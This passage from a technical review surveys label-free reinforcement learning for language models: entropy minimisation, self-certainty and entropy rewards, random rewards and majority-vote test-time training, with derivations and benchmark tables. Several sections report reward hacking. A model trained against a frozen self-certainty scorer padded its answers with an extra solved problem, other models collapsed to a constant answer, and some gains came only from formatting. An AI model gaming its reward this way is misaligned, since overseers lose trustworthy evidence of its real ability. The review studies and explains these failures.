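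The study's most eye-catching comparison is also harder to interpret because the test is small. On SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 4.6% to 10.7%, above GPT-4o's 9.2%. This means the model went from solving three problems to seven, while GPT-4o solved six.

The clearest failure was in predicting a person's values, where accuracy barely moved. The model read 52 statements describing one survey respondent's views and then chose which new statement that person would agree with. The best of the three methods gained less than the sampling error, which is about 0.6 points on a test of 5,400 such questions. A model can be confident about what people in general believe and still predict one person's views poorly.

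### How the runs avoided collapse

Every training run in these comparisons was stopped early based on validation accuracy, after 40 steps of EM-FT and 100 steps of EM-RL. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, so the stopping point depended on labels even though the loss used none. Agarwal and colleagues write that EM-RL can converge on large datasets, but a run that ends near its best validation score gives little evidence of this because accuracy may decline later.

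The EM-RL runs also had a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to offer much protection. Adding a KL penalty to EM-FT only lowered its mathematics average from 40.2 to 39.6. The entropy floor is a firmer limit, but only EM-INF has one. Early stopping was probably the safeguard that mattered during training.

### One prompt and ten steps

Gao and colleagues needed even less data. They applied the token-averaged EM-FT loss to a single problem. They sampled several answers to each candidate problem and chose the one with the highest variance in correctness. If a model solves a problem with frequency p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time.

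One problem that met this criterion is to find the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The training loss doesn't use the listed answer, so the error doesn't affect it. But choosing a problem by this criterion does require answers, so "unsupervised" describes the loss better than the whole procedure.

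Training lasted ten steps, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate 20 times that of Agarwal and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 53.0 to 78.8. A model trained for 1,000 steps with verified rewards, also on one problem, scored 78.6. Results for other starting models were much weaker. The scores below are averages over six tests of mathematics, logic and programming.

| Starting model | Before | After training on one prompt | After training on many prompts |
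|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 32.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3 | 44.5 | 48.2 |

Llama's average gain was small, but its scores on some benchmarks changed a lot. Its MATH500 score fell from 49.0 to 42.6, while its score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, rose from 25.6 to 37.8.

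Entropy minimisation made SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, worse. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they continued to minimise entropy after reinforcement learning, whereas minimising entropy first produced consistent gains. They attribute the decline to entropy minimisation locking in narrow, overconfident outputs when it follows reinforcement learning. A model that has already been sharpened may also have little to gain from more sharpening, which would fit the small drop in performance for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

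Even for the model that gained most, mathematics scores peaked at around step 10 and then declined. The loss kept falling throughout, so a developer without labelled problems would not be able to tell from it that the scores had started to drop.

Results also varied greatly between random seeds, which determine the random choices in a run. With identical settings, one seed's average mathematics score could be twice another's, so Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models and based each conclusion on at least 16 seeds. But their tables report peak performance, and they preferred a sampling temperature of 0.5 during training because the results varied more, giving more chances of a high peak. The score of 78.8 therefore describes a very good run, and someone who trains one model should expect a lower score.

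### How much of the gain comes from lower entropy

The starting scores in both studies look low. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* collects evaluations in which untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 64% on MATH500, compared with 53.0 and 43.8 in these studies. Measured from 64, the rise to 78.8 is 15 points instead of 26, and the rise to 70.8 under EM-RL-token is 7 instead of 27. These smaller figures may understate the gains, because better prompts and answer parsing could raise the trained models' scores too. But a different prompt might have achieved at least part of the gain without training.

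The gains might also arise because Qwen2.5 saw the test problems during pretraining and sharpening merely helps it recite them. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a later version of the one-prompt study, tests this with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data without the test problems. Training on one prompt still improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming, which memorised answers cannot explain.

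Raising entropy can also help. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one prompt with a loss that rewards higher entropy and has no term for correct answers. Its MATH500 score rose from 39.8 to 63.8 by step 60. If opposite objectives both produce gains of more than 20 points on related models, a higher MATH500 score is weak evidence that lowering entropy caused the gain. Both objectives may reduce the same problem, such as poor answer formatting.

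Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, separated entropy from accuracy more carefully. They gave each response a random reward of 0 or 1, regardless of whether it was correct. With GRPO's usual clipping, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell, and its accuracy sometimes fell too. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved.

Their experiments also suggest why Llama gained so little from entropy minimisation. On hard competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little meaningful improvement. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved steadily on the same problems, so the Llama architecture itself is not an obstacle. Improvement seems to depend on whether the model already assigns most of its probability to correct responses to the training problems.

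### What a KL penalty does to the optimum

Agarwal and colleagues say that the entropy reward dominates the KL penalty when β is below 1. For the trajectory-level objective, one can work out exactly what happens on either side of that value. The KL divergence is −H(π) − E[log π_ref(y|x)], where H(π) is the trajectory-level entropy, so the objective becomes

J(π) = E[log π(y|x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
= −H(π) − β(−H(π) − E[log π_ref(y|x)])
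= (β − 1) H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The penalty contains an entropy bonus of its own, which opposes the reward. At β = 1 the two cancel.

When β is below 1, whether it is 0.001 or 0.9, the coefficient of H(π) is negative, so lower entropy is better. The other term is largest when all the probability is on the response that is most likely under the reference model. Giving that response probability 1 also makes the entropy zero, so it is the optimum for each prompt. If several responses are tied for most likely, giving any one of them probability 1 is optimal.

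When β is above 1, higher entropy is better, and the optimum spreads its probability. Dividing J by β − 1 gives H(π) + α E[log π_ref(y|x)], where α = β/(β − 1). This equals a constant minus the KL divergence from π to the distribution

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^α

so J is largest when π = π*. With β = 2, the exponent α is also 2, and the optimum is the square of the reference distribution, rescaled to add up to 1. If a reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing by that sum gives the β = 2 row of this table.

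| β | Exponent | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.517 | 0.295 | 0.189 |

Because the exponent applies to whole responses, it can change which opening is more likely. In the earlier example with two openings, if the continuations after the likelier one are all equally probable, setting β = 2 reduces that opening's share from 60% to 23%, because squaring shrinks many small probabilities by a larger factor than one large one. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that, in general, this distribution favours tokens whose continuations are more predictable, compared with sharpening each token separately.

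Other researchers have aimed for such a distribution directly, without entropy training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a sampling program based on it matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests without changing the model. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such programs don't reach the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation and mostly pick out high-probability responses. When Talwar and colleagues trained models towards an exponent of 4, which corresponds to β = 1.33 here, the gains over ordinary low-temperature sampling were noisy and depended on the model and the task, so getting closer to the optimum does not reliably improve accuracy.

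### Why a constant answer can still appear

With any positive β, the optimum depends on π_ref(y|x), and therefore on the prompt. If the reference model's most probable response to some question is not "0", a model that answers "0" to every question has missed the optimum. Something in the training process must have caused this, such as an update on one prompt that changed the outputs for others through shared parameters. Under plain entropy minimisation, by contrast, the constant answer is as good as any other.

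Once a model always gives the same answer, a small penalty does little to help it recover. For β below 1, putting probability 1 on any single response is a local optimum, as long as the reference model gives that response some probability. Near certainty, moving a little probability to a better response raises the entropy by more than it reduces the penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives the right response to a question a probability of 0.5 and "0" a probability of one in a million, and the trained model now divides all its probability between these two. If s is the right response's share, the gradient raises s only when

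ln((1 − s)/s) < β/(1 − β) × ln(0.5/0.000001)

The logarithm on the right is 13.1. Solving for s gives the share that the right response needs before training starts to favour it.

| β | Share needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 49.7% |
| 0.04 | 36.7% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.0002% |

At 0.001, the penalty makes the right response the best solution in principle, but training moves towards it from almost the same starting points as with no penalty. This calculation uses the exact gradient. Even where the gradient favours the right response, a model that almost never samples it would also need a long time to find it by reinforcement learning.

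One way to remove these local optima is to stop the score from changing with the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) studies this version of the objective, in which the reward is log π_ref(y|x), the log-probability under the frozen starting model. Tomihari and Sato show that the optimum is then π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β, for every positive β. The two formulas agree once one notices that

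E[log π_ref(y|x)] = E[log π(y|x)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Freezing the score is thus equivalent to adding 1 to β. Even a coefficient of 0.001 gives a total of 1.001, just above the point where the local optima disappear. The exponent is then 1,001, so the model still ends up putting almost all its probability on one response to each prompt, but it is the response the reference model prefers. Shared parameters can still interfere with reaching that solution.

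### When the most probable response is empty

The exact optimum may itself be close to constant, because a language model's most probable response can be very different from its typical ones. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched exhaustively for the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. For the base model LLaMA-7B, it was the empty response on 70.7% of them. The rate was lower for two instruction-tuned versions, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. On another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder for having no output.

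This can happen even in a well-trained model. An open-ended request has an enormous number of good responses, which must share the probability, but only one empty response. Yoshida and colleagues found that most of the instructions for which LLaMA gave a real answer more probability than an empty one were factual questions with one short answer.

Mathematical derivations can be worded in many ways too. Suppose a model writes 300-token solutions with an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, or 90 nats in all. If these solutions are equally likely, each has a probability of about e⁻⁹⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. An empty response that appears once in a billion samples is far more probable than any one solution, so with β below 1 the optimum is to write nothing. Setting β = 2 squares the probabilities, which still leaves nearly all the probability on the empty response. The solutions' total probability exceeds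 that of the empty response only when β is above 90/20.7 = 4.3, where 20.7 is the surprisal of the empty response in nats.

Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens for Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems, and the LLaMA figures come from older models and general instructions. Those figures still show that a KL penalty towards the starting model guarantees a useful optimum only if that model's most probable responses are useful. In the short training runs of 2025, the models improved long before they reached any such optimum.

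## Confidence as the only reward: early gains and later decline

Reinforcement learning needs only one number for each rollout, so a measure of the model's confidence can replace the check for a correct answer. Two methods from May 2025, Intuitor and RENT, did this with GRPO, and both raised mathematics scores without labels. Another group then trained with similar rewards for 80 steps and found that accuracy often fell below its starting level.

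### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token distribution p is from the uniform distribution U, averaged over the T tokens of a response:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is also a comparison with the uniform distribution, but with the two arguments exchanged, since KL(p ‖ U) = log V − H. Entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight.

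With a vocabulary of only three tokens, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.112 nats, close to the 0.099 nats for 0.98, 0.0199 and 0.0001. Self-certainty rises from 1.98 in the first case to 3.28 in the second, because the last token is a hundred times less likely. In a full vocabulary, the score therefore depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities are for the thousands of tokens the model would almost never choose, and it has no upper limit.

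Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the dataset that MATH500 comes from. Each update used 128 problems, with seven rollouts per problem, and the KL coefficient was 0.005. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a given program's output.

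| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as matching GRPO in mathematics and generalising better to code. Intuitor also learned faster at first. After ten updates it scored 81.1 on GSM8K and 61.8 on MATH500, against 75.8 and 59.6 for GRPO. Over the rest of the pass through the data, Intuitor's scores fell slightly while GRPO's kept rising, so all of Intuitor's gain in mathematics came in the first ten updates.

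The KL penalty made little difference to the model's mathematics score, which was 59.8 on MATH500 without it. But without the penalty, the model scored only 8.1 on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the untrained model, so the penalty seems to matter most for abilities that the training problems do not exercise.

### A frozen scorer and how the model exploited it

Intuitor scores responses with the current model, so the scorer changes after every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a scorer frozen at the starting model. Around the 100th update, the model trained against the frozen scorer began to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The added text raised the score because self-certainty is averaged over tokens. If a 300-token solution averages 15 and the model adds 300 highly predictable tokens that average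 19, the score rises to 17.

Freezing a log-probability reward removes local optima, but the remaining optimum is only as good as the score. With the penalty weight β at 0.005, the factor exp(r(y)/β) in the optimal policy is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times larger for a response that scores 0.1 higher than another. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which changes the exact factor, but a penalty this small still lets the model move towards very rare kinds of text that the scorer rates highly.

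Training stayed stable with the changing scorer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it prevents this exploitation. Their results with larger models suggest that it isn't enough. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes solved the given problem and went straight on to an unrelated one. Training with the original settings and a changing scorer made this more pronounced, and the model collapsed almost immediately. A simpler system prompt, a learning rate 30 times lower and 16 rollouts per problem stabilised training. The model's MATH500 score then rose from 63.6 to 75.0, the same score as when it was trained with correct answers.

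### Entropy as the reward, and which tokens matter

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues introduce RENT (Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization). Like EM-RL-token, RENT uses negative token-level entropy as the reward, but it averages this over the response instead of summing it. The researchers trained five Qwen and Mistral models on each of five benchmarks separately, and accuracy rose in all 25 combinations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems.

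For every benchmark except GSM8K, the model trained on the test questions, without their answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues did this deliberately, as a form of test-time adaptation like Tent's, but most of the scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would answer new questions. For GSM8K, the model trained on a separate set of questions, and its accuracy also rose.

The RENT paper also tests which tokens' entropy best tracks correctness. It measures how well the model's confidence on different parts of each response, such as the first part, the last part, the last ten tokens or a random selection, correlates with whether the answer was right. The correlation was strongest for tokens near the end of the response and weak for early tokens, but even the strongest stayed below 0.3. RENT's reward averages over the whole response, so much of it comes from tokens that carry almost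 no information about correctness. Plots of whole training runs show a far closer relationship between confidence and accuracy, but any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

### Eighty steps with three rewards

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared self-certainty, RENT's token-level entropy and a trajectory-level reward, the log-probability of the response divided by its length. They followed Intuitor's set-up closely, with the 7,500 MATH problems, 128 problems per update and a KL coefficient of 0.005, but sampled eight rollouts per problem. They describe all four of the starting models below as base models, but the two Qwen3 models already wrote long, self-checking solutions, so those two had probably had some training in reasoning.

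| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Trajectory | 52.4 | collapsed | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trajectory | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
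| Qwen3-1.7B | Token | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trajectory | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Trajectory | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Token | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

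These are scores on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues summarise the pattern as a rise for roughly 20 steps, then a decline. It is clearest for self-certainty on Qwen2.5-3B. In the runs that collapsed, gradients grew extremely large and responses suddenly became much shorter.

Qwen3-4B trained on token-level entropy also declined on AIME 2025, rising from 50.0 to 61.5 by step 20 and then falling to 30.8, although its MATH500 score was still almost 20 points above its starting value after 80 steps. Length limits probably explain the difference. Responses could run to 20,480 tokens on AIME but only 3,072 on MATH500, where untrained Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer and then ran out of room while checking it. A model that learns to write less can therefore score higher on MATH500 even if its reasoning gets worse. The AIME scores are imprecise because each problem is worth nearly four points,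 but a 30-point fall from the peak is still large.

The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which kept most of its gains on MATH500 under all three rewards and rose from 26.5 to between 76.6 and 83.0 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its extensive mathematical pretraining, which would let it reason well with less deliberation. Its very low starting score on GSM8K also left more room for improvement, and 80 steps may have been too few to show a decline.

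Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by contrast, got worse from the start. With self-certainty as the reward, its MATH500 score fell from 63.6 to 49.6, and the two entropy rewards eventually made it collapse. Not every instruction-tuned model gets worse, since RENT improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The conflict with Intuitor is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues report 61.2 on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-3B after one pass through the 7,500 problems, or about 59 updates, and accuracy stayed near its peak during a second pass. Zhang and colleagues report 49.6 at step 60 for the same model and reward. The two groups used different training software, and Gao and colleagues had already found that the random seed alone can change results greatly. Without repeated runs, it isn't clear which result is more typical.

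### The covariance lemma

Zhang and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work to explain why all three rewards lower entropy. It assumes that every context has its own separate logits. If an update changes these by Δz, the entropy changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the model. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. The lemma follows from the entropy gradient that also drives direct entropy minimisation. Multiplying it by Δzᵢ and adding up gives −Σᵢ pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)Δzᵢ, and because −H is the average of ln p, this sum is the covariance with its sign reversed.

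In an idealised algorithm called natural policy gradient, the change in a token's logit, Δz, is the learning rate η times the advantage. If the reward is ln p, the advantage is ln p + H, where H is the entropy. The covariance between ln p and Δz is then η times the variance of ln p, which cannot be negative. For tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance is 0.133, so an update with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.013 nats.

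For self-certainty, Zhang and colleagues use the gradient of the score itself, which is pᵢ − 1/V for token i. Both this gradient and log pᵢ increase with pᵢ, so again their covariance cannot be negative.

The proofs don't fully match the training runs. Intuitor never follows the gradient of self-certainty directly, and when Zhao and colleagues did, accuracy rose at first and then the model collapsed. The proof for the trajectory-level reward assumes that more likely responses get higher rewards, but dividing log-probability by length can reverse that order. A 10-token response with a log-probability of −5 gets −0.5, while a far less likely 100-token response with a log-probability of −20 gets −0.2. Still, Zhang and colleagues measured a steady fall in entropy under all three rewards. The lemma doesn't cover accuracy, which must depend on what else the model loses as its entropy falls.

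### Fewer words of doubt

Self-certainty training reduced the models' use of words that tend to introduce a doubt, an assumption or a new approach. Zhang and colleagues counted 14 such words, including "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which tend to appear where the next token is uncertain. The frequency of these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% in Qwen3-1.7B's responses and from 0.7% to 0.3% in Qwen2.5-3B's.

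A polynomial division problem shows how rewarding only confidence could first help and then harm. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept revisiting how to write it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps of training with token-level entropy, it gave the correct answer concisely. After 80 steps, it chose a quick method, added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to get −5x instead of −13x, and stopped without checking. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence.

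The word counts cannot explain the whole decline. Between steps 40 and 80 of self-certainty training, Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 score fell by seven points, while the frequency of these words stayed at 0.3%. A loss of useful doubt may have contributed, but nobody tested this, for example by restoring the words and measuring accuracy again.

### Mixing base and instruction-tuned weights

Instruction-tuned models usually start with lower entropy than base models. To see whether this explains why they gain less, Zhang and colleagues created intermediate models by averaging the two sets of weights:

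θ = r · θ_instruct + (1 − r) · θ_base

They then trained each one with self-certainty.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights (r) | Initial entropy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or none |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that initial entropy largely determines whether this kind of training helps. But adding instruction-tuned weights also makes a model better at following instructions, including those about how to present an answer. If training mainly teaches that skill, models that already have it would gain little regardless of their entropy, and the experiment would give the same result.

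### How much of the rise is formatting

Grading programs often expect the final answer in a particular place, such as a LaTeX box, and mark a correct answer elsewhere as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 responses by both correctness and format. The scores match those of the self-certainty run.

| Step | Right, good format | Right, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format | All right answers |
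|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

By step 20 the grader accepted 28 more answers, but the model was giving two fewer right answers than before training. The early rise in this run was therefore entirely formatting. By step 40 the model had lost another 28 right answers, with no formatting errors left to fix. (The paper's text gives 235 right answers at step 40, which is actually the number of wrong ones.)

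Prabhudesai and colleagues addressed the same question by training models with a reward for correct formatting alone.

| Model and test | Before | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 9.7 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 0.0 | 28.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 82.7 |

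RENT usually did better than the format reward, and the paper concludes that RENT improves reasoning as well as formatting. The large gap on AIME supports this, although the model had trained on those 30 questions. The GSM8K result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics should not score 28% where a general model a fifth of its size scores 64%, so the format reward had probably left many formatting problems unfixed, and RENT may have gained part of its advantage by fixing them.

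### What random rewards achieve

A confidence reward could also work because almost any training improves certain Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Its MATH500 score started at 49.4 and rose by 21.4 points with rewards assigned by coin toss, 24.1 with rewards only for a chosen wrong answer, and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. The uninformative rewards mostly did not help Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models tested, these rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

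Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0% of the time. If these rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. More frequent code can therefore account for only about half of the gain from random rewards.

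Random rewards are unrelated to the model's confidence, so the covariance lemma predicts no systematic change in entropy, but GRPO's clipping can cause one. With random rewards, clipping on average pushes a token's probability back up once it falls below 0.8 times its old value, and back down once it exceeds 1.2 times that value. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw this bias in a problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO favoured whichever action was already more likely and a standard policy gradient did not.

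*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the habit being amplified is recall of leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems.

Training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the rewards were correct. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. These problems need long, exact calculations, so they differ from MATH500 in more than novelty, and the model may have had no useful behaviour for random rewards to amplify.

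Chen and colleagues reply that their training data is not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That addresses leaked training problems, but Wu and colleagues had measured leaked test problems. Chen and colleagues' stronger evidence is that a Llama-based model improved under random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found something similar with prompts made of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line. The pattern held for OLMo-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so random rewards can make an existing behaviour more common in families other than Qwen.

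Prompting can have nearly as large an effect as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who collected the higher baseline scores for this model, point out that in quite a few cases the starting model beats the trained one when the starting model is tested correctly. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to name clipping as the explanation and to say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, still treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

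Confidence carries more information than a random reward. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards in Intuitor's set-up, its performance got much worse. Intuitor also raised the MATH500 score of an OLMo-2 model from 30.2 to 37.2, almost the same as the 37.4 it reached when rewarded for correct answers, and that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6 to 47.6. Leaked questions probably don't explain OLMo-2's gain, because its training data is public. Formatting could still explain it, because Zhao and colleagues did not count how many of the untrained models' errors were right answers in the wrong place.

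## Majority voting: the same final answer to every question

A majority-vote reward depends only on a response's final answer, so a model cannot raise it by padding the text with predictable tokens, as happened with Intuitor's frozen scorer. The model can still earn full reward by always giving the same answer. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way ended up answering "1" to every question.

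### How a vote lowers answer-level entropy

Let p(a) be the probability that a response ends in answer a, and let m be the most common answer. In a large group the vote almost always picks m, so responses ending in m have an advantage of 1 − p(m) and all others −p(m). Under the same idealised assumptions as before, the covariance lemma gives the approximate change in the answer-level entropy H for a learning rate η:

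ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz) = −η p(m)(ln p(m) + H)

The bracket is never negative, because ln p(m) is the largest value of ln p and −H is the average. For answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a step with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.017 nats, whichever answer is correct. He et al. accordingly treat majority voting as a limiting case of sharpening. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that, with exact expected rewards, repeated updates move all the probability to the answer that was most common at the start.

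Real groups are small, so the majority answer in a sample can differ from the model's most common answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this error from cases where the model's most common answer is itself wrong. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, the first wins 73% of majority votes with nine rollouts and about 88% with 33. More rollouts make the likelier answer win more often, which helps if that answer is right but makes a wrong label more likely if it isn't.

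### Training on the test questions

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on the test questions without their answers. For each question, they sample 64 responses, take the most common final answer as the label, and use 32 of the responses for a GRPO update. The table shows accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
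|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of the gain on MATH500 probably comes from learning to finish within the length limit, as with the Qwen3 models trained on confidence alone. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the problems at the easiest of five levels but 36.3% at the third. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them, in 624 tokens on average.

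After training, single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right more often than the majority vote of 64 responses had been before training. If training on each question had only made the model more likely to give its initial majority answer to that question, accuracy could not have risen above that of the initial majority vote. Something the model learned on one question must therefore have helped it on others.

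On AIME 2024, the vote initially produced the correct label for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, most wrong responses still differ from it, so they correctly receive 0. The 92% is less impressive than it seems because the untrained model was right only 12.9% of the time. Giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The errors also fall on the responses that GRPO reinforces most. The most common answer made up 16.6% of the untrained model's responses. If a wrong answer wins the vote with that share, each response ending in it gets an advantage of +2.24, while all the others, including any correct ones, get −0.45.

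### A softer vote

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one. A response with answer a earns a reward of p(a), the share of responses in its group that gave that answer. The average reward is Σ p(a)², the chance that two random responses give the same answer, which reaches 1 only when the answer-level entropy is zero.

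If a group contains only two different answers, GRPO's rescaling gives EMPO and the majority vote the same advantages. With three different answers the advantages can differ, as they do when eight responses split four, three and one.

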